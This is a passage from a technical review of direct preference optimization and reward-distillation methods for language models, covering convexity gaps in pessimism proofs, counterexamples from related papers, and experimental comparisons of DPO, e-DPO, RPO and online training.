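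### A gap in the proof of Theorem 2

Swapping the maximum and the minimum is valid if the set of reward functions is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members. A list of two or more different reward models is not convex, and a small calculation shows that the theorem can then fail.

Suppose a prompt has two responses, equally likely under the reference policy, and $\beta=1$. One reward model scores the responses (1, 0) and the other (0, 1). A policy that gives the first response probability $p$ has an advantage of $p-0.5$ under the first model and $0.5-p$ under the second. The smaller of these is never above zero, and the KL penalty can only lower the score. The reference policy scores 0, so it is the pessimistic optimum.

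Theorem 2 gives a different answer. The optimal policies for the two models have probabilities (0.731, 0.269) and (0.269, 0.731), and both have a forward KL of 0.12, so either is acceptable under the theorem. But the first has an advantage of −0.231 under the second reward model and a reverse KL of 0.111, so its worst-case score is −0.34, worse than leaving the model untrained.

The theorem holds if we add all mixtures of the two reward models. The equal mixture scores both responses 0.5, so its optimal policy is the reference policy, with a forward KL of zero. Adding the mixtures does not change the pessimistic objective, because a weighted average of two scores is never below the lower one.

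The gap matters most for e-DPO, whose loss compares the policy with individual reward models rather than mixtures of them. In this example, the loss is lowest near one of the two lopsided policies when $\gamma$ is small. The pessimistic interpretation of dp-DPO still holds if the policy can represent any reward function, because the reward functions within a given mean-square distance of one model form a convex set.

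### The convexity objection to p-DPO

Neural networks of a fixed size do not generally represent a convex set of reward functions. Huang, Zhan and colleagues base an objection on this in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (ICLR 2025). They consider DPO with an added fine-tuning term that raises the log-probability of responses sampled from the reference policy. That term is the forward KL penalty up to a constant, so p-DPO is a method of this kind. They list the paper by Fisch and colleagues among those that propose such methods.

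Huang and colleagues consider a method robust if the amount of data it needs to compete with a given policy depends only on how well the data cover that policy. They measure coverage by the average of $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ over the policy's own responses. Methods without pessimism, such as DPO, need enough data to cover every policy they might choose. Earlier proofs that DPO with fine-tuning meets this standard assumed convexity, and Huang and colleagues show that the method can fail when convexity doesn't hold.

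Their counterexample has two equally common prompts, four responses and only two candidate reward functions. On the important prompt, the reference policy gives a safe response with reward 0.5 half the time, and each of two rare responses with probability $1/(2n)$, where $n$ is the number of preference pairs. One reward function scores the first rare response 1 and the second 0, and the other does the reverse. There is at least a 6% chance that neither rare response appears in the data. Both reward functions then fit the data equally well and have the same forward KL, so the method may choose the wrong one.

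With 1,000 pairs and $\beta=0.05$, the wrong policy gives the worthless rare response 96% of the time on this prompt. Huang and colleagues prove that, for $\beta$ up to $1/(2\log n)$, the method's average reward is at least 1/16 lower than that of always giving the safe response, however large $n$ is. For larger $\beta$, the loss on the other prompt shrinks no faster than $1/\log n$.

The cause is the same as in the two-response calculation. The average of the two reward functions would score both rare responses 0.5, and its optimal policy would give the safe response 99.8% of the time. That policy would fit the data just as well and have a lower forward KL, so the penalty would select it if it were in the policy class. The example is artificial, with only two policies and an unlucky choice between them. It rules out a general guarantee but does not show how often p-DPO fails on ordinary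 data.

The objection does not apply to Theorem 1, whose proof never swaps a maximum and a minimum. But plain distillation is not pessimistic. In the same example, a reward model fitted to the data could just as easily be the wrong function, and the policy would copy it. An e-DPO ensemble containing both functions would produce the same tie if its training pairs did not distinguish between the two rare responses.

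Huang and colleagues' own method, chi-squared preference optimization ($\chi$PO), changes one part of DPO by replacing $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ with $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}+\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ and clipping the resulting gap. This corresponds to adding a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty, and the added penalty grows with the probability ratio rather than just its logarithm. If rewards range from 0 to $R$, the optimal policy can multiply a response's reference probability by at most roughly $1+R/\beta$, compared with $e^{R/\beta}$ under the KL penalty alone. For $R=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, these limits are about 11 and 22,000.

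With a suitable $\beta$, the shortfall against any chosen policy shrinks as $\sqrt{C/n}$, where $C$ is that policy's coverage measure. The proof does not need convexity, but it assumes that the preference pairs come from the reference policy, that implicit rewards are bounded, and that the policy class contains the optimum of the new objective. Choosing the best $\beta$ requires knowing $C$.

### When the data come from another model

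Many preference datasets contain responses from other models, which breaks the first of these assumptions. *Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) studies this case and distinguishes two types of reward hacking. In Type I, a poor response with few comparisons looks good by chance. In Type II, a good response with few comparisons looks bad, and training damages a model that was already good.

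Preference labels often favor the worse response by chance, since even a one-point lead in reward leaves a 27% chance of the opposite label. Rashidinejad and Tian construct problems with three possible responses in which one such label can make DPO, IPO and, for $\beta$ up to 1/3, $\chi$PO fail. With a probability of at least 10%, these methods lose more than 0.15 in reward on a scale from 0 to 1, even though more than half the data cover the best response. In a second construction, DPO with a fine-tuning term on the preferred responses also loses more than 0.1, even though training starts from the best available policy. The proofs do not cover distillation, but a reward model fitted to the same misleading label could pass the error on to the policy.

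Their remedy, POWER-DL, has one part for each type of error. POWER optimises against the least favourable reward function that fits the data, but replaces the KL penalty with a weighted entropy, which rewards spreading probability over many responses. Under regularity conditions on the reward functions, this becomes a DPO-like loss with log-probabilities divided by response length and a fine-tuning term on the preferred responses. Rashidinejad and Tian prove that POWER competes with the best policy that the data cover. With enough data, POWER solves their Type I example, but it loses more than 0.2 on the Type II example.

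Dynamic labels are meant to address Type II errors. Each label starts at 1 and moves during training towards the value at which the gradient would be zero. The model's preferences stay close to their initial values for pairs with few comparisons, whose labels stop changing early, and converge to the observed frequencies for pairs with many. The proof assumes that annotators repeatedly compare a few responses, which is rare in language datasets, so the theorem is of little help in deciding which labels to trust.

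*Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning* (Ahmed, Wang and Wang, 2026) applies pessimism to each response separately, giving each one an estimated reward $r$ and a margin of error $\kappa$. The worst case is then $r-\kappa$ for every policy, so the optimal policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{(r-\kappa)/\beta}$. These intervals form a convex set, which avoids the problem with Theorem 2. In the two-response example, an estimate of 0.5 and a margin of 0.5 for each response correctly give the reference policy. The paper's method for calculating $\kappa$ requires a chain of comparisons linking all of a prompt's responses, which preference datasets for language models lack.

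*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) takes the worst case for each response over several policies instead of several reward models. Its method, PEPO, splits the preference data into separate parts and trains a slightly conservative version of DPO on each. It then generates a response with probability proportional to the lowest probability any policy gives it, after a correction for scale. To sample exactly, PEPO draws a response from one policy and accepts it more often when the other policies also give it high probability. Sampling takes longer when the policies disagree.

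PEPO's guarantee depends on the coverage of a single policy and does not require knowing where the responses came from. But Barla and colleagues prove it only for finite tables of prompts and responses, and the error bound grows in proportion to the number of possible responses, so it is useless for free text. Even for two prompts and four responses, their formula requires 23 policies at 95% confidence.

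Their language-model experiments used far fewer policies and a faster approximation that combines them token by token. On UltraFeedback, whose responses come from many models, this version beat the initial Llama model in 76.1% of comparisons, compared with 70.7% for $\chi$PO and 69.7% for DPO with fine-tuning. Barla and colleagues leave open whether any DPO-like method can have such a guarantee for general policy classes when the source of the data is unknown.

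## Experiments with distillation and with explicit reward models

### Summaries with a length bias

Fisch and colleagues tested distillation on summaries of Reddit posts, using training data whose length bias they controlled. They first trained an "oracle" reward model on human judgements from the TL;DR dataset, and used it to relabel every pair. The oracle scored the longer summary higher in 61% of pairs. They then drew seven training sets of 30,000 pairs, in which the share of pairs with the longer summary labelled as better ranged from 20% to 80%, in steps of 10 points. The sets that mostly favour shorter summaries are the hard ones, because their length bias is the opposite of the oracle's.

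All the policies and reward models started from PaLM 2-XS, a small Google language model. Policy training ran for 10,000 steps of 16 pairs each, or about five passes through the data. Fisch and colleagues used a validation set to select models and to tune $\beta$ for each method, so the comparison used DPO at its best, before any late collapse. They scored each policy by the oracle's average reward for its new summaries, compared with the oracle's reward for the fine-tuned model's summaries.

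All three distillation methods (d-DPO, dp-DPO and e-DPO) beat DPO and IPO when the longer summary was preferred in 50% of pairs or fewer, and e-DPO was generally the best. Above 60%, d-DPO scored highest and beat DPO and IPO. These differences were statistically significant, but neither result covers the 60% setting, which is closest to the natural rate of 61%. p-DPO, which uses no reward model, gave no benefit over the distillation methods, so the gains seem to come from the distillation loss. The error bars reflect the limited number of test examples, and Fisch and colleagues did not check extensively how much results varied between training runs.

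### What the ensemble's designers knew

Fisch and colleagues trained the five reward models in e-DPO's ensemble on different subsets of the biased data, chosen so that the longer summary won in 20%, 40%, 50%, 60% or 80% of the pairs. During training, the policy's implicit reward tended to match the reward models whose bias was opposite to that of the policy's training data. Fisch and colleagues suggest that this explains e-DPO's success on the hard sets.

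But a developer can build such an ensemble only after identifying length as the problem, and could then rebalance the data and run ordinary DPO instead. The experiment does not include that comparison. In the hardest set, 6,000 pairs favour the longer summary and 24,000 the shorter, so a balanced subset would still have 12,000 pairs. Fisch and colleagues saw no gain when they built an ensemble without such knowledge, from checkpoints of a single reward model. The objection does not apply to d-DPO, which uses no information about length.

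The oracle also made the task easier than learning from people. It both labelled the training data and scored the results, so the "true" preferences came from a reward model. Another reward model trained from the same base can probably match those preferences more closely than those of a group of annotators who disagree.

Training reward models adds a moderate amount of computation. Based on the hardware and speeds that Fisch and colleagues report, training one reward model took about 15% as much computation as training the policy, and training five would take about 75% if each ran for the same number of steps.

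Ensembles were already common in RLHF. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used a gold reward model in place of human judges, as Gao and colleagues had done. They optimized policies against the lowest score in an ensemble, or against the average score minus a penalty for disagreement. Both approaches reduced overoptimization, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it in their reinforcement learning runs.

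Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) were more cautious in *Helping or Herding?*, which Fisch also co-wrote. They found that ensembles worked better when the members came from separate pretraining runs than when they differed only in fine-tuning. Even then, policies could exploit errors that all the members shared. This fits the later result with checkpoints, since successive versions of one model are likely to make similar mistakes. In *WARM*, Ramé and colleagues (2024) used less compute by averaging the weights of several reward models into one.

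### Helpfulness and the fall in likelihood

The second test used Anthropic's Helpfulness dataset without any added bias, and Gemini 1.0 Ultra compared the responses.

| Comparison | Wins | Ties | Losses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| e-DPO against the fine-tuned model | 65.8% | 1.3% | 32.9% |
| d-DPO against the fine-tuned model | 65.6% | 1.0% | 33.3% |
| DPO against the fine-tuned model | 64.2% | 1.0% | 34.8% |
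| e-DPO against DPO | 49.7% | 3.4% | 46.9% |
| d-DPO against DPO | 48.2% | 3.6% | 48.2% |

In their conclusion, Fisch and colleagues call the gains on unbiased data "modest but consistent". But d-DPO only tied with DPO when the judge compared them directly, and e-DPO's 2.8-point lead would need about 4,700 independent comparisons to be significant at the 5% level. The paper gives neither the number of comparisons nor a margin of error. The introduction's description is more accurate: "similar performance" to earlier methods when the data are unbiased.

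An appendix reports whether the methods stop preferred responses from losing probability. Adding the forward KL penalty to either DPO or distillation made the probabilities of both preferred and rejected responses fall less, and slowed the policy's drift from the reference policy. The penalty used samples from the reference policy, so it protected the preferred responses indirectly.

The appendix attributes this improvement to the penalty, not to distillation. This fits the theory, in which the distillation loss fixes the ratio of two responses' probabilities but not their total. But p-DPO, which has the penalty, did no better than the distillation methods on summaries, and d-DPO, which lacks it, did best on the sets that favoured long summaries. Preventing the collapse and improving the summaries were therefore at least partly separate effects.

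### DRDO, a rival method

Nath and colleagues tested e-DPO as a baseline for their own method, Direct Reward Distillation and policy-Optimization (DRDO). DRDO gives the language model a second output that predicts a reward for each response. One part of the loss trains this output to match an explicit reward model's reward gaps between preferred and rejected responses. The other part makes preferred responses more likely and rejected ones less likely, with more weight on pairs the model does not yet order confidently. DRDO needs no reference policy during training.

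They trained Phi-3-Mini on the Reddit summaries and tested it on news articles, with GPT-4o as the judge. DRDO beat e-DPO in 78.3% of comparisons and DPO in 80.8%. On AlpacaEval, a set of 805 general instructions, DRDO won 62.0% of comparisons with e-DPO and 61.6% with DPO. The results changed little when they trained only on the summary pairs that annotators had found easy to judge, or only on the hard ones.

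GPT-4o also compared the models' summaries with human-written ones. The human summaries won 52.8% of the time against DRDO, 54.4% against e-DPO and 58.5% against DPO. e-DPO appears slightly better than DPO, but the difference is only about twice its standard error. According to one passage in the text, GPT-4o chose the generated summaries slightly more often, which contradicts the table. The table is probably right, because the text also describes DRDO as the best of the three on this test.

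These results are hard to reconcile with DRDO's large lead over e-DPO. If GPT-4o's choices followed the Bradley-Terry model, DRDO's 78% win rate against e-DPO would imply a win rate of about 75% against the human summaries, but the actual rate was 47%. GPT-4o may have been responding to features that distinguish the models' outputs from one another but matter less in comparisons with human writing.

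The e-DPO baseline was also weaker than the original. Its three reward models differed only in the random starting weights of their final layer, so it lacked the original's deliberate variation in length bias. The test is therefore better evidence of how e-DPO performs with an ordinary ensemble, which is what most developers would have, than with the original one.

Nath and colleagues assume that true rewards are finite and that two nearly equal responses have a reward gap of about zero. Under these assumptions, distillation should barely change the odds between the two responses, which contradicts their further argument that e-DPO can drive those odds to infinity. That argument would apply only if the reward model itself produced unbounded scores.

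In a small ablation with 40 prompts, the full DRDO method beat a version with only reward distillation 90% of the time. This result is weak evidence against Fisch and colleagues' method, because DRDO's distillation term trains a separate output and affects the response probabilities only through shared layers.

### Reward-aware preference optimization

NVIDIA introduced a similar loss, reward-aware preference optimization (RPO), and used it at much larger scale to train Nemotron-4-340B-Instruct, which has 340 billion parameters. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) later extended RPO into a general framework that includes DPO, IPO and the distillation loss as special cases.

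RPO also matches the policy's implicit reward gap to an explicit one, but developers can choose how to measure the mismatch. The version used for Nemotron converts both gaps into preference probabilities and takes the KL divergence between them, whereas distillation uses the squared difference between the gaps. The Nemotron version resembles DPO with labels that give the probability that a response is better, such as 88%, instead of only marking the winner.

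The choice between squared difference and KL divergence changes which errors matter. If the policy's gap is one point too small, the squared difference is 1 whether the target is 0 or 5. The KL divergence is 0.12 when the target is 0 but only 0.005 when it is 5, because the preference probability for the better response is already close to 1.

Sun and colleagues compared the losses by treating the scores of NVIDIA's 340-billion-parameter reward model as ground truth. They used fine-tuned Llama 3 models to generate responses to 120,000 prompts, and paired the best response to each prompt with a random one. The table shows how often the trained models beat their starting points on AlpacaEval prompts, according to the same reward model.

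| Method | Responses | Source of rewards or labels | 8B model | 70B model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | Offline | True judge | 71.6% | 82.2% |
| RPO, KL divergence | Offline | True judge | 72.8% | 80.9% |
| RPO, squared difference | Offline | True judge | 62.8% | 73.7% |
| RPO, KL divergence | Online | True judge | 77.9% | 85.5% |
| RPO, KL divergence | Online | Learned reward model | 58.5% | 52.2% |

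With two responses per prompt, the squared version equals d-DPO's loss up to a scaling factor. It trailed DPO by about nine points at both sizes, even though its target rewards came from the true judge. This result is the strongest evidence against plain distillation as a general replacement for DPO.

The setting favoured DPO, since the labels had no noise or deliberate bias and the responses came from the model being trained. Fisch and colleagues found their clearest gains where the labels were misleading. The KL version of RPO performed about as well as DPO, so the problem may be the squared difference, which penalises an error in the size of a large gap as heavily as an equal error in a close comparison. Neither group tested the KL version on the biased summaries.

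### Whether explicit rewards generalise better

Distillation assumes that an explicit reward model is a better guide than the implicit reward that DPO learns from the same data. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, using Gemma and Mistral models of 2 and 7 billion parameters. They trained both kinds of reward on one preference dataset and measured how often each ranked the preferred response higher, both on held-out data from the same source and on other datasets. The explicit model was more accurate in 52% of the comparisons between the two on the same source, and in more than 90% on the other datasets. On the other datasets, the implicit reward was on average 3 percentage points less accurate, and 7 at worst.

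Razin and colleagues, in their 2025 paper on implicit rewards, found a more mixed pattern with six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters:

| Training data | Test data | Explicit accuracy | Implicit accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UltraFeedback | Held-out UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Paraphrased or translated responses | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
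| RewardMATH | Held-out RewardMATH | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | General chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Lin and colleagues did not study code generation or reasoning tasks, which may explain why they saw a more consistent advantage for explicit models.

The difference comes from how the two rewards are computed. An explicit reward model scores a response from a vector that represents the whole text. Training that raises the score of one response also tends to raise the scores of others with similar vectors, even if they use different words. An implicit reward is a sum of log-probability changes over tokens. Making one word more likely at one position makes alternatives such as its synonyms less likely there, so a good paraphrase can lose reward.

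In a controlled test, Razin and colleagues trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer four phrases expressing agreement over four expressing disagreement. Both kinds of model ranked the original phrases perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still always right, but the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time, so they almost always preferred disagreement.

Another possible explanation for the gap in accuracy is that an implicit reward model must learn to generate good answers as well as recognise them. Razin and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but can be very hard to find. The implicit model never generated a correct route, yet it identified valid ones with 99.3% accuracy, compared with 98.0% for the explicit model. The need to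 generate answers therefore does not explain the gap, though it could still affect the quality of the policies that DPO and RLHF produce.

More accurate rewards can lead to better policies. Lin and colleagues trained Gemma-2B with DPO and then ran two more rounds, in which a reward model labelled newly generated responses. The win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with an explicit reward model, but reached only 11.1% with the implicit reward.

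Distillation can use only part of this advantage. An explicit reward model gives the policy better targets for the pairs the model scores, but the policy still learns them by changing token probabilities, so it may generalise to other responses as poorly as a policy trained with DPO. One way to test this would be to score many more pairs, including paraphrases.

### Online sampling or the reward model

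RLHF may owe some of its success to online training rather than to the reward model. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, studied the effect of online training by using IPO's loss both online and offline. In the online version, a preference model trained on the same data as the offline policy chose between newly sampled responses. A separate "golden" preference model evaluated the results on summarization, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat.

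Online training generally did better than offline training at the same KL divergence from the starting policy, and its peak performance was higher on all four tasks, even though Tang and colleagues combined results from many hyperparameter settings for the offline method and used only one for the online method. They tested several explanations, including the wider range of responses seen online and the quality of the offline responses, but none convincingly accounted for the gap. The gap also persisted with larger policies and a different type of loss.

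The offline policies were better at classifying preference pairs but worse at writing responses, and overall the two abilities had little correlation. The accuracy figures for explicit and implicit rewards therefore do not show which training method produces better policies. Offline training improved when the data came from a distribution close to the starting policy. Distillation could therefore benefit from using pairs sampled from the reference policy, but Sun and colleagues trained on such samples, and their squared loss still performed worse than DPO.

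Their online results also depended heavily on the reward model. Online training beat every offline method in the table when the true judge supplied the rewards, but it did worse than all of them with a reward model learned from the preference data, and the 70B model then barely improved on its starting point. The learned reward model's scores kept rising while the true judge's scores fell.

This conflicts with the findings of Tang and colleagues, whose online method also relied on a model learned from the same preference data. The cause of the disagreement is unclear because the two studies used different models, data and losses. Early stopping does not explain it, since Sun and colleagues selected their checkpoints on validation prompts. Together, the studies suggest that online sampling can help, but only if the reward model stays accurate on the new responses.

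Distillation is also closer to reinforcement learning when it is done online. Sun and colleagues prove that the squared RPO loss, applied to fresh samples, gives the same updates as REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), a reinforcement learning method that compares each response's reward with the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt. Offline distillation and RLOO can therefore target the same reward gaps and differ only in where the responses come from.

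### What developers use

Developers have used both approaches, sometimes within the same company. Fisch and colleagues cite Meta's Llama 3 and the Allen Institute's OLMo as large projects that adopted DPO. According to Sun and colleagues, Meta repeated offline training as it collected new preference data. NVIDIA used offline RPO for Nemotron-4-340B-Instruct but RLOO for the later Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), another online method that scores several responses to each prompt and compares them.

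Sun and colleagues recommend repeated online training when developers have a strong reward model or an automatic way to check answers, as in much of mathematics and code. They recommend repeated offline training on new preference data when human labels are the main resource. In both cases they favour the KL version of RPO over the squared loss used in distillation.
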